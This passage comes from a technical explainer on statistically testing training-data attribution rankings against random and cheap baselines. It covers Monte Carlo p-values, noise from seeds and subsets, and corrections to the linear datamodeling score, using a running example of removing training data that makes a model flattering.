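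The length example has a similar ambiguity. Each long example contributed nine times as much flattery as a short one, so the ranking correctly put long examples first. If the developer can delete only 1,000 examples and wants the largest reduction in flattery, the comparison with uniform random selection is the relevant one. The length-matched comparison shows that sorting by length would have worked equally well.

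It isn't always clear whether length is a nuisance or part of what a method should find. The translation method that chose longer sentences mostly selected ones close to the average length in the target task, although it had no explicit information about length. *Spokes* (2026) uses gradients to select diverse pretraining documents. Its selections averaged 1,482 tokens, compared with 1,230 for random documents, even after a control that truncated the text. The paper suggests that the extra length probably reflects the natural diversity of the data. If so, matching on length would cancel some of the diversity the method was meant to find.

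The developer has to say in advance which explanations would make a success uninteresting, and match the random baseline on the properties behind them, because no statistical test can determine which ones matter. I would also report the ranking's margins over both the uniform and the matched baseline, because the difference between them shows roughly how much the matched properties account for.

The mixture experiment by Jia and colleagues allows a similar comparison. Training on short documents alone gave a HELMET score of 49.44. Replacing about a third of them with random long documents raised it to 50.72, and using long documents selected by the ranking instead raised it to 55.31. Of the 5.87-point gain, 1.28 points came from including long documents and 4.59 from choosing among them. The 1.28 points don't isolate the effect of length, because the short documents came from a different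 corpus.

### Cheap rankings as a harder test

A developer can beat random selection by sorting examples by length or searching them for keywords, which takes much less compute than many attribution methods. A stricter baseline is a simple ranking of this kind. Common choices are BM25, the similarity between text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), length, and the model's loss on each example. The null hypothesis is that the attribution ranking does no better than the simple one. Rejecting it suggests that the attribution method adds enough to justify its extra compute. If the test fails to reject it, both rankings may still be good.

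Keyword search can be a difficult baseline to beat. Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25, a keyword search method, to find documents related to science questions that OLMo 2 had just learned to answer, then replaced those documents and retrained. For the smaller of their two models, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. When they chose the documents with DPR, a search method based on embeddings, accuracy fell only to 59.4%. Some tests favour BM25 by rewarding shared wording, so Jiao and colleagues reduce this advantage by paraphrasing text in their fact-tracing task. Across their whole benchmark, no method was best at everything, and simple alternatives sometimes matched or beat attribution.

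In the maths experiment, LESS beat random selection, but neither it nor three other methods that select data for a particular target beat choosing the longest solutions, which averaged 58.73. Choosing the solutions with the highest perplexity, and so the highest loss per token, gave 57.93. Lee and colleagues' method, DeGMatch, reached 60.73 with 86.9 million tokens, about 60% as many as the longest solutions contained. Neither more text nor a simple preference for length can explain DeGMatch's lead over the longest solutions, so that lead is better evidence for the method than its lead over random selection.

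A ranking that takes little compute is a stricter baseline than random selection only if it performs better, which isn't guaranteed. The longest programming solutions did worse than random ones, and so did all the generic quality rankings that Jia and colleagues tested. Their model scored 51.05 on HELMET after training on random long documents and 47.41 after training on those with the highest perplexity. If they had used only the perplexity ranking as a baseline, random selection would have appeared to improve the score by more than three points.

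## How is a null distribution built from random retrains?

Removing the ranking's top 1,000 examples lowered the developer's flattery rate to 15%, and the p-value is roughly the share of random removals that lower it to 15% or less. This approximation is close enough with 100 random removals, but a developer with a large model may be able to run only a handful, and the p-value must then be calculated more carefully.

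### From random draws to a p-value

The procedure is the same whether the test keeps the top *k* examples or removes them:

1. Before any retraining, fix *k*, the constraints on the random draws, the query set, the outcome measure and the direction that counts as success.
2. Draw *B* random sets of examples under those constraints, each independently of the others.
3. Retrain once for each random set and once for the ranking's top *k*, using the same training recipe and a new seed each time.
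4. Measure the outcome of every retrain in the same way.
5. Count *b*, the number of random results that are at least as good as the ranking's result, and compute the Monte Carlo p-value, *p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *B*).

If the developer removes 19 random sets and one of the resulting models has a flattery rate of 15% or less, *b* is 1 and the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A rate of exactly 15% counts toward *b*. Such ties are common when the developer measures flattery on only 200 prompts, because the rate can then change only in steps of half a percentage point.

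The formula counts the ranking's own run as one of the draws. If the ranking is worthless, its result comes from the same distribution as the random results, so it is equally likely to take any of the *B* + 1 places in the sorted results. It therefore comes first with probability 1/(*B* + 1), and the probability that at most *b* random results match or beat it is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

The simple share *b*/*B* is slightly too small to use as a p-value. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains the problem to geneticists, who often compare a difference between two groups with the differences they get after shuffling the group labels. The share is an unbiased estimate of the tail probability, which is the chance that a random result is at least as good as the observed one. But the estimate is noisy and can fall below the threshold when the true tail probability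 is above it. Suppose a fifth of all possible random sets would do at least as well as the ranking. Three random draws would all do worse about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), giving a share of zero. A developer who made 20 draws and accepted any share of 0.05 or less would pass a worthless ranking with probability 2/21, nearly twice the intended rate.

A p-value of zero would wrongly imply that a worthless ranking could never do this well. The ranking's top *k* is itself one of the sets that a random draw could produce, so a developer who retrained on every possible set would find at least one that did as well. Trying only some of the sets can't provide stronger evidence than trying them all. Zeros are most harmful when researchers run many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value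 of zero, and those would stay significant under any correction for the number of tests.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact when the draws are distinct from each other and from the observed arrangement. Repeated draws make its p-values slightly too large. This hardly matters when each draw picks 1,000 examples from 10,000, because the same set will practically never come up twice. It could matter for a tightly matched baseline with few possible sets.

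The number of random draws limits how small the p-value can be. With *B* draws, the minimum is 1/(*B* + 1), reached when the ranking beats every random set. That is 0.25 for 3 draws, 0.05 for 19 and 0.01 for 99. Even if removing the top-ranked examples eliminated flattery completely, the p-value would still be 0.25 against three random removals. Lowering the minimum requires more random retrains, not more test prompts.

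### The ranking's run must be exchangeable with the random runs

The argument that every place in the sorted list is equally likely depends on exchangeability. This means that if the ranking is worthless, someone who saw the *B* + 1 results without labels could do no better than chance at picking out the ranking's result.

The developer can easily break this condition by accident. They might tune the learning rate on the ranking's subset and reuse it for the random subsets, report the best checkpoint for the ranking's run but the last one for the random runs, or take the random results from an older experiment that used different software. In each case, the ranking's run could stand out for reasons unrelated to the choice of data.

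The ranking's model and the random models must also be evaluated in the same way. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked an unchanged language model the same 200 maths problems twice, taking its single most likely answer each time. Sixteen problems switched between right and wrong when the server handled 64 requests at once, compared with four when it handled one at a time. A developer who evaluated the ranking's model in large batches and the random models one request at a time would add more noise to the ranking's result than to the baselines.

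A worthless ranking can also choose a set that no random draw would resemble. Suppose the scores depend mainly on writing style, which has nothing to do with flattery but differs between forums. The top 1,000 examples might then come almost entirely from one forum, while a random draw takes a few from each. If some forums contain much more flattery than others, removing a whole forum could lower the flattery rate a lot or raise it. Random draws average over the forums, so they give similar results each time. The ranking's result would therefore fall outside the range of the random results more often than the p-value implies. The developer can fix this by making the random sets as concentrated as the ranking's, either by matching on source or by drawing whole forums at random.

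### Selection noise and training noise

Two random removals can give different results because they removed different examples or because the two training runs differed by chance. The variation between subsets is selection noise and the variation between runs on the same data is training noise. If the two are independent, their variances add up:

variance of one random result = σ²(selection) + σ²(training)

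A null distribution needs retrains on several random subsets. If one random subset is retrained with five seeds, the spread in the results reflects only training noise, and the distribution is centred on a subset that may be better or worse than most.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured both kinds of variation. They trained language models from scratch on 70 billion tokens at a time to test a filter called UCE. The filter scores each document by whether removing it would bring the corpus's word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmark tasks, then keeps the best fifth. It isn't an attribution method in the usual sense, because it never looks at a trained model, but the experiment is a keep-top-*k* test with a random control of the same number of documents. For selection noise, Kim and colleagues drew three random subsets of FineWeb-Edu,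 a collection of educational web pages, and trained on each with the same seed. For training noise, they trained on one random subset with three seeds. The standard deviations of average accuracy on the seven tasks, in percentage points, were:

| Model size | Between random subsets | Between training seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 3.33 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.09 |

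If the figures for the larger model are accurate, models trained on two random subsets would typically differ by about 0.64 points (0.45 × √2). Retraining on only one random subset with five seeds would miss this variation, because the results would be within a few tenths of a point of each other. A model that scored 0.6 points higher would then look exceptional, so an ordinary random subset could easily be mistaken for one chosen by a successful ranking.

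These figures are very rough, because each comes from three runs. If the results follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to about six times it. Even the fivefold gap at the larger size could be luck. If the two kinds of variation were equally large, three runs of each would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

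The two columns also don't fully separate subset variation from training noise because, as with paired seeds, fixing the seed removes only part of that noise. The random subsets' match to the benchmark's word frequencies, which is the property the filter uses, varied by less than 0.001 bits, so some of the variation between subsets is probably training noise. Giving every random run a new subset and a new seed avoids this problem, since the combined spread is then right without separating the two sources.

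Kim and colleagues list the filter's selection noise as zero because the filter always picks the same documents. A comparison with random selection still has to allow for selection noise, because under the null hypothesis the filter's set is one of many that chance could have picked, and those sets differ in how good they are.

### How many seeds per subset?

Retraining on each subset with *R* seeds and averaging the results reduces training noise but leaves selection noise untouched:

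variance of an average over *R* seeds = σ²(selection) + σ²(training)/*R*

Using the smaller model's figures, the standard deviation is 0.49 points for a single run and 0.35 for an average over three seeds. Adding more seeds could not bring it below 0.26. For the larger model, averaging over three seeds reduces it only from 0.46 to 0.45.

If the ranking's result is an average over *R* seeds, each random subset's result must also be an average over *R* seeds. Comparing the ranking's average with single random runs makes the null distribution too wide, so useful rankings fail the test more often. If the ranking is run only once and the random results are averages, the null distribution is too narrow and worthless rankings pass more often. The developer can use the same *R* seeds for the ranking and every random subset to keep the results exchangeable and get the advantages of paired seeds.

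With a fixed amount of compute, using more seeds per subset means testing fewer random subsets. Twenty retrains cover the ranking and 19 random subsets with one seed each, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. With four seeds each, they cover the ranking and only four random subsets, which raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.20. More seeds are worthwhile when training noise dominates and the developer already has the compute to test enough subsets.

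Kim and colleagues' main comparison uses three seeds for the filter and three for a single random subset. On FineWeb-Edu with the larger model, the filter averaged 64.64% and the random subset 62.80%. A t-test on those six runs gives a t-statistic of about 14, and the paper reports p-values below 0.005 for all comparisons of this kind, though it presents them as descriptive. These results are strong evidence that the filtered subset is better than that particular random subset. The test leaves out selection noise, the variation between random subsets, so it doesn't show whether the filtered subset is better than random subsets in general.

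### A t-test for a handful of draws

Few developers can afford 19 retrains of a large model. With only three to ten random draws, they can get more out of the results by assuming that these follow a bell curve. Let *x* be the ranking's result, *m* the mean of the random results and *s* their standard deviation. Then

*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s*√(1 + 1/*B*))

and the developer looks up the p-value in a t-distribution with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the noise in the ranking's own result and the 1/*B* for the error in estimating the mean. Using *B* − 1 degrees of freedom allows for the error in *s*.

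Crawford and Howell proposed this test for comparing one person with a small control group. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of someone who tastes words, used it to test the null hypothesis that the person's score comes from the same distribution as the controls' scores. The study warns against simply counting standard deviations from the mean when there are fewer than 50 controls. Doing so treats *s* as known exactly and makes the person look more unusual than the evidence supports.

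The p-value also depends on whether the test is one-tailed. *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data* gives an example with ten controls whose mean is 0.5 and standard deviation is 0.1. A patient who scores 0.4 has an absolute *t* of about 0.95. The paper reports a one-tailed probability of 0.365, but that is the two-tailed value, and the one-tailed probability is about 0.18. A developer who predicted in advance that the ranking would lower the flattery rate needs the one-tailed value.

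In their selection-noise experiment, Kim and colleagues trained on the filter's subset and on three random FineWeb-Edu subsets at each of two model sizes. All four runs at each size used the same seed, which makes their results comparable. The filter's subset beat all three random ones at both sizes.

| Model size | Filter | Random mean | *s* | *t* | p-value from *t* | Rank-based p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
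| 1.34 billion | 61.68% | 58.95% | 0.26 | 9.1 | 0.006 | 0.25 |
| 3.33 billion | 64.39% | 62.85% | 0.45 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.25 |

For the larger model, *t* is about 3, compared with 14 for the test with one random subset. A developer who treated 0.45 as the exact standard deviation would find the filter 3.4 standard deviations above the mean and report a p-value of about 0.0003, more than 100 times too small.

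The two p-values in each row differ because the rank-based one uses only the order of the results, while the t-test also uses the size of the filter's lead. The t-test therefore needs extra assumptions, namely that the random results are independent and roughly bell-shaped, and that results from a worthless ranking would have the same spread. Three results are too few to check the shape, so the 0.049 depends on the tail of an assumed curve. A bell shape is least plausible for a rate near 0% or 100%, where results bunch up against the limit. The filter also has other support here, because it beat its random control for every training seed at both sizes and on a second corpus.

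With few draws, the ranking has to beat the random mean by more to reach significance, even when the t-test's assumptions hold. To reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05, its result has to be 3.4 standard deviations better than the random mean with three draws, 1.9 with ten, and 1.8 with 19. Most of this drop comes from the first few extra draws. With 19 draws, the rank-based test can also reach 0.05, and it needs no assumption about the distribution's shape, so there is little reason to rely on the t-test at that threshold.

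### Which spread does an error bar show?

Papers often write a result as a mean plus or minus a standard deviation, and the same notation can describe very different kinds of variation:

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the spread describes |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts or tasks | The trained model or the method | How much difficulty varies between prompts or tasks |
| Training seeds | The subset | Training noise |
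| Random subsets | The seed | Mostly selection noise |
| Random subsets and seeds | The recipe and constraints | The null distribution for a single run |

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the first row. STRIDE is an attribution method that learns small adjustments to a model's internal activations to imitate the effect of training on different subsets. The researchers used it to rank 100,000 instruction examples separately for each of 66 tasks, fine-tuned a small language model on the top 1,000 for each task, and scored its answers by word overlap with reference answers. The average score was 49.65 ± 22.08 for STRIDE and 42.97 ± 23.46 for random selection.

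According to the paper, those standard deviations are taken across the 66 tasks, not across retrains. Some tasks are much harder than others whichever examples the model trains on, so most of the spread has nothing to do with the choice of data. The lead of 6.7 points is less than a third of one standard deviation, which would mean almost nothing if the spread were across retrains, but here it doesn't show that the lead is negligible. The standard deviations also can't show that the lead is real, because they would look much the same if STRIDE had gained about seven points on every task or gained 40 on some and lost 25 on others.

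A better analysis would take the difference between STRIDE and random selection on each task and look at the spread of the 66 differences. Its value would depend on how the researchers drew the random examples. The average would cover 66 random subsets and 66 training runs if they drew a new subset for each task, but if all tasks shared one subset, a poor draw could lower every random score.

Confusing variation between test questions with variation between training runs can reverse a conclusion. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning a language model on its own answers. STaR keeps answers that match the known solution, while majority voting keeps answers that agree with the majority of the model's attempts. They counted how many problems each model lost the ability to solve for every problem it gained. In the first pair of runs, majority voting had the lower ratio, 0.55 compared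 with 0.70 for STaR. With two more seeds, majority voting's ratios were 1.53 and 1.33, compared with 0.74 and 0.45 for STaR. Majority voting raised accuracy by 4.0 points in the first run but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the other two.

Xu and colleagues found that pooling the problems from the two later seeds gives a p-value of 0.0076, but declined to use it as evidence. The same randomness in training affects all 175 problems scored in a run, so pooling them treats two training runs per method as if they were hundreds of independent tests.

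The null distribution is itself an estimate. Xu and colleagues evaluated the same untrained model 11 times on 60 competition problems and counted problems that appeared to become solvable from one evaluation to another. These were false alarms, since the model had not changed. In one comparison, none of 25 previously unsolved problems met their stricter definition of solvable, giving a false-alarm rate of zero. Over all 110 comparisons, the rate was 5.8%. Estimates from only four of the evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and nine evaluations were needed for every estimate to fall within two percentage points of 5.8%.

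That experiment involved no retraining, so nine is not a general rule for random retrains. It does show the risk of drawing a band around a few random runs and counting any result outside it as a success. The Monte Carlo p-value and the t-test both account for the small number of draws, but a band of the mean plus or minus two standard deviations doesn't.

### What cheaper retrains add to the uncertainty

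Repeating full training 20 times is infeasible for the largest models, so researchers use a smaller model, a short period of further training or a single training step. A p-value from such a test applies to the reduced experiment. Applying it to full training adds an error that more random draws can't reduce, because every draw shares it.

Kim and colleagues' results at two model sizes give some idea of this error. On FineWeb-Edu, DSIR, which samples documents whose short word sequences resemble the target's, beat random selection by 1.03 points with the smaller model and trailed it by 0.03 with the larger one. On DCLM, another web corpus, the embedding-based method BETR led the UCE filter by 0.47 points with the smaller model and trailed it by 0.73 with the larger one. BETR's lead is about one standard deviation between seeds, so it may be noise. DSIR's lead is harder to explain that way,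 and a developer who had tested only the smaller model would have expected an advantage over random selection that the larger model didn't show.

The spread may not carry over either. In the same experiments, the measured variation between seeds fell from 0.41 points at the smaller size to 0.09 at the larger, while the variation between subsets increased. Three runs per figure can't establish a trend, but they don't support using *s* from a small model to judge a large one. Where possible, the developer should run a few random draws at full size, even if most of the null distribution comes from the proxy.

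The substitute that needs the least compute skips retraining. Dagli and colleagues describe a tail-patch score, which takes one gradient step on the 10, 20 or 50 highest-ranked examples and measures how much the model's probability for the test text rises. They subtract the change that follows one step on a random set of the same size. Each step takes so little compute that a developer could try 999 random sets and get a p-value as low as 0.001. A low p-value would show that the top examples have an unusual immediate effect on a finished model, but not how the model would differ if it had been trained without them.

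Continued training is a compromise between these extremes. The developer can build a valid null distribution by continuing from one checkpoint on several random subsets, but that distribution applies only to training from that checkpoint.

At large scale, even continued training may take too much compute to repeat. Kim and colleagues tested their filter on a model with 30 billion parameters by continuing its training on 200 billion tokens, with the filtered web text in place of the usual web portion. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 71.17% to 74.28%. Continuing on the full production mixture of about 2 trillion tokens raised it to 75.61%. Kim and colleagues note that this was one run with one seed and describe the result as a saving in tokens. No run used randomly chosen web text in place of the filtered text for the same 200 billion tokens, so the comparison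 can't show how much of the 3.11-point gain came from the filter.

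## What score does a worthless ranking get on a correlation test, and what does a perfect one get?

Comparing a ranking's top *k* examples with random sets requires at least one new retraining run for every ranking tested. A correlation test requires retraining only on random subsets, so the same runs can be used to score any number of rankings. Scores range from −1 to 1. With 12 subsets, a worthless ranking can easily score 0.3 rather than 0, and on one common image benchmark even a perfect ranking would score less than 0.5 if each subset is trained with a single seed.

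### From random subsets to a score

The usual correlation test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from the first section. In full, the procedure is:

1. Draw *M* random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction α of the examples.
2. Retrain *R* times on each subset *S* with different seeds, and average the *R* outputs for each query *q*. Call this average *f*(*S*).
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its members: *g*(*S*) = Σ τ(*i*), where the sum runs over the examples *i* in *S* and τ(*i*) is the score of example *i* for query *q*.
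4. Order the subsets by predicted output and again by observed output, and compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two orders. Without ties, this is LDS(*q*) = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*M*(*M*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a subset's two ranks.
5. Average LDS(*q*) over all the queries.

To test the flattery ranking this way, the developer would retrain on, say, 100 random halves of the 10,000 examples and measure each model's flattery rate. If the ranking is good, the halves with the highest total scores should produce the models that flatter most often.

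Researchers usually set α to one half, but the number of subsets varies a lot. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) uses 100 subsets for language models. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 100 for most models and 64 for image generators. *Daunce* uses 2,000 subsets and averages over 10,000 queries.

Steps 1 and 2 don't involve the attribution method, so researchers can store the subsets and their outputs as a retraining bank, and anyone can later test a new method on it by adding up scores. Vary and colleagues have published three banks that took 28,000 retrains in total. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), tests of this kind typically need hundreds or thousands of retrains, which is too much compute for tuning a method's settings. A shared bank avoids that retraining,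 but a method tuned on a bank will look better on it than it really is.

### What does a worthless ranking score?

If the scores carry no information about a query, the predictions are equally likely to fall in any order relative to the observed outputs. The LDS for that query then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(*M* − 1).

| Subsets | Standard deviation for a worthless ranking | Score that one worthless ranking in twenty exceeds |
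|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of seeds. Averaging 40 seeds per subset makes each output more accurate, but a worthless ranking tested on 12 subsets will still get a correlation of 0.50 or higher about one time in twenty.

The table applies to a single query. If *Q* queries gave independent results, averaging them would divide the standard deviation by √*Q*, so 2,000 queries would reduce 0.30 to less than 0.01. However, as Vary and colleagues point out, each training run supplies the outputs for every query. If a subset produces an unusually good model, the loss may be low on most queries. A worthless ranking that happens to give this subset a high total will then score higher by chance on all of those queries.

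How much this matters depends on how similar the queries are. For each pair of queries, take the rank correlation between their predictions and multiply it by the rank correlation between their observed outputs. Let *r* be the average of these products over all pairs. The standard deviation of a worthless ranking's average LDS is then

√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*Q*) / √(*M* − 1)

Suppose the correlation between queries is 0.5 for the predictions and 0.4 for the outputs, so their product, *r*, is 0.2. With 12 subsets and 2,000 queries, the standard deviation is 0.13, about 20 times what independent queries would give. Adding more queries would barely reduce it, because the 2,000 queries are equivalent to only about five independent ones. If the developer uses one summed ranking for every query, the predictions are identical across queries and *r* is the average correlation between the outputs.

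In other cases *r* is close to zero and averaging works very well. Vary and colleagues scored TRAK on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, using separate attribution scores for each image. With four subsets, and after a correction described below, the typical error in the average LDS was 3.2% of its value on the full bank. A worthless ranking's score on a single query with four subsets has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the errors for different images must have been nearly independent. Language-model losses on similar texts probably move together much more, but the developer can check whether they do.

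### Shuffling the bank

The developer can measure the null distribution without more retraining. The outputs in a bank form a table with one row per subset and one column per query. The developer shuffles the rows, so that each subset's predictions are compared with another subset's outputs, and recomputes the average LDS. Repeating this 999 times gives a null distribution, and the Monte Carlo p-value from the previous section applies unchanged.

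Each shuffle has to move whole rows so that every query's column is reordered in the same way. Shuffling each column separately would break the correlation between queries and make the null distribution far too narrow in the example above.

This test can also produce much smaller p-values than a comparison with a few random removals. Even 12 subsets can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, so a worthless ranking would almost never predict the order of all 12.

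The alternative is to shuffle the attribution scores among the training examples, again in the same way for every query, and recompute each subset's total. As in a top-*k* test, shuffling within groups is stricter. If longer examples contribute more to flattery, a ranking based only on length could beat the row shuffle, but it would have little advantage over a shuffle among examples of the same length.

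### The ceiling set by training noise

A perfect attribution method would predict the average output of models trained on each subset. The observed outputs also contain training noise, which no score computed from the data can predict, so even this method would get a correlation below 1.

Vary and colleagues calculate how much less. Let λ be the ratio of seed variance to subset variance described in the first section. Their formula uses the Pearson correlation, which is computed from the values themselves instead of their ranks:

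observed correlation = true correlation × 1/√(1 + λ/*R*)

The true correlation is the one the method would get if the developer averaged infinitely many seeds for each subset. With fewer seeds, noise shrinks the measured correlation, an effect that Charles Spearman described in 1904 and psychologists call attenuation. Setting the true correlation to 1 gives the ceiling, which is the score expected from a perfect ranking. The table uses the median noise ratios for the three published banks.

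| Bank | Subsets × seeds | Queries | λ | Ceiling with one seed | Ceiling with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small image classifier | 300 × 40 | 2,000 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI question answering, BERT | 400 × 20 | 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 400 × 20 | 481 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The ceilings are approximate because noise ratios differ between queries. Rank correlations are also slightly lower than Pearson correlations. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding Spearman ceilings are about 0.46 and 0.75.

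The same LDS can therefore mean very different things. On the WikiText-2 bank, EK-FAC scored 0.464 with five seeds per subset. Removing the effect of training noise would raise this only to about 0.48, so nearly all of the shortfall from 1 has other causes, such as errors in EK-FAC's attribution scores. On CIFAR-10 with one seed per subset, 0.46 would be about the highest score any method could get. Two papers can also correctly report different scores for the same method if they use different numbers of seeds.

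For a fixed number of retrains, using one seed per subset is the best way to find out whether a ranking beats chance, even though more seeds would raise the ceiling. With 100 retrains on CIFAR-10, each on a new subset, a perfect predictor would score about 0.48, which is 4.7 times the standard deviation of a worthless ranking's score. Using 20 subsets with five seeds each would raise the perfect predictor's score to 0.77, but that is only 3.4 times the standard deviation, which is larger with fewer subsets. More seeds per subset are needed to estimate how good the ranking is.

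### Correcting the score for noise

Extra subsets can't remove attenuation. If every subset gets five seeds, the LDS settles at its five-seed value however many subsets the developer adds. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it, which requires at least two seeds per subset:

1. For each subset, compute the mean output and the variance between seeds.
2. Average those variances over the subsets to estimate the training noise.
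3. Compute the variance of the mean outputs between subsets, and subtract the training noise divided by *R*. What remains is an estimate of the variance caused by the data.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation as usual, but use this smaller variance for the outputs.

Suppose there are two seeds per subset, the mean outputs have a variance of 3, and the average variance between seeds is 4. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 2, which leaves a variance of 1 for the data. If the ordinary correlation is 0.35, the corrected one is 0.35 × √3, or about 0.61.

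This correction requires the seeds for a subset to be independent. The WikiText-2 bank reuses the same seeds for every subset, so a seed that raises the output for all of them would look like noise, although it can't affect their order. To remove this effect, Vary and colleagues first subtract each seed's average over all subsets. The correction can also fail when there are few subsets, because the estimated noise may exceed the total variance, in which case the basic algorithm returns 0.

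Correcting the score doesn't make it more significant. For a single query, the correction depends only on the observed outputs, so it multiplies the ranking's result and every row-shuffled result by the same factor. With 12 subsets, two seeds and CIFAR-10's noise ratio, the standard deviation for a worthless ranking would rise from 0.30 to about 0.50, so a corrected score of 0.6 would be unremarkable.

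The correction reduces the compute needed for an accurate estimate. With plain averaging, the developer has to add both seeds and subsets, and halving the error takes about eight times as many retrains even with the best balance between the two. With the correction, it takes about four times as many. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, two seeds with the correction left much less bias than 20 seeds without it.

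A developer who wants to compare a new method with published results may prefer the ordinary five-seed score, which includes the attenuation. Vary and colleagues reconstruct it by estimating the corrected score and the noise ratio from two seeds, then applying the attenuation formula with *R* = 5. Across the three banks, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed averaging with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrains.

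If predictions and outputs jointly follow a bell curve, the corrected Pearson correlation *p* can be converted to the Spearman correlation that papers report with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(*p*/2). Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and numbers of seeds and models, the average discrepancy from what this assumption predicts stayed below 0.006. However, the language-model data departed measurably from a bell curve, so the conversion needs checking on new tasks.

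The attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which trained model the method analysed. Averaging them over several models usually raises the LDS, and a similar formula predicts the increase. If *c* is the ratio of noise to signal in the scores, going from *K* models to *E* multiplies the correlation by √((1 + *c*/*K*)/(1 + *c*/*E*)). With *c* = 2, a method that scores 0.30 with two models should score about 0.39 with ten. Forecasts from two models, or five for TRAK on CIFAR-10, were within 0.008 of the measured score on all three banks. The developer can use these forecasts to tell whether a method scored badly because it is poor or because it used too few models.

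### Correcting for a small number of subsets

Spearman's correlation also tends to come out too low when there are few subsets. Its average value over repeated samples is

((*M* − 2)ρ + 3*t*)/(*M* + 1)

where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and *t* is the true Kendall correlation. Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of subsets and takes the share that the method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It is usually closer to zero than Spearman's, and for modest correlations in bell-curve data it is about two-thirds as large, so it pulls the average down. A method with a true Spearman correlation of 0.50 would average about 0.41 with four subsets, 0.46 with 12 and just under 0.50 with 100. Worthless rankings aren't affected, because both correlations are zero.

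A formula published by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948 removes the bias exactly, provided there are no ties. It needs at least three subsets and uses the Spearman and Kendall correlations measured on the same data:

corrected Spearman = ((*M* + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall)/(*M* − 2)

This correction matters more when results are averaged over many queries, because averaging can shrink the random error but not the bias. For one query with 12 subsets, the bias is much smaller than the random error. In Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, bias accounted for most of the error, and 32 subsets with the correction reproduced the result for all 300 subsets in the bank as accurately as 96 without it. The correction would save fewer subsets with one query, or with queries whose outputs rise and fall together.

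### Scores that are accurate for one run only

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) avoid training noise in *MathaMAGICal* by holding every random choice fixed. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and traces of computer code. Each of the 200 test problems was an addition followed by a multiplication, a combination that never appeared in the training data.

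The attribution method MAGIC works backward through every training step to calculate how a slight change in the weight of each 512-token block would alter the test loss. The retrains resume from the same saved state with the same data order, so only the removed blocks differ. Training noise therefore no longer limits the highest score a ranking can get, and one retrain per subset is enough. Each subset leaves out 1% of the blocks instead of half.

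On a full run of 30,518 steps, a quantity that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, until 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the size of this quantity gave finite scores for every block, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. The p-values were 0.50 and 0.60. Each LDS used 12 subsets, and with that many, the LDS of a worthless ranking has a standard deviation of 0.30.

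The experiment couldn't have ruled out a moderately useful method. A correlation of 0.217 on 12 subsets has a rough 95% interval of −0.4 to 0.7, and combining the two seeds as if they were independent narrows it to about −0.3 to 0.6. But the experiment did show that the full-run scores were far less accurate than the scores for short stretches of training.

For the short tests, the researchers started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained for 100 more steps on new blocks, and attributed only those steps. They used 48 subsets and eight queries for each of four checkpoints:

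| Problems solved at the checkpoint | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

With 48 subsets, a worthless ranking's score for one query has a standard deviation of 0.15, so chance can't explain any of these scores. Fixing the random choices also made very small effects measurable. At the first checkpoint, the test loss typically varied by only 0.08% between subsets. In a smaller model, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps but fell to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400, with the same number of examples per step.

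Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler method that compares each block's gradient with the test gradient at the starting checkpoint. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21 in their six tests, even though its ranking looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful. A reader who inspected only the top of the list would have been misled.

MAGIC's near-perfect scores apply only to the run that produced them. Block rankings from runs that used the same blocks but a different batch size, optimiser or numerical setting had rank correlations of −0.01 to 0.09 with each other. Rankings from different seeds correlated at 0.00 to 0.08. The top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

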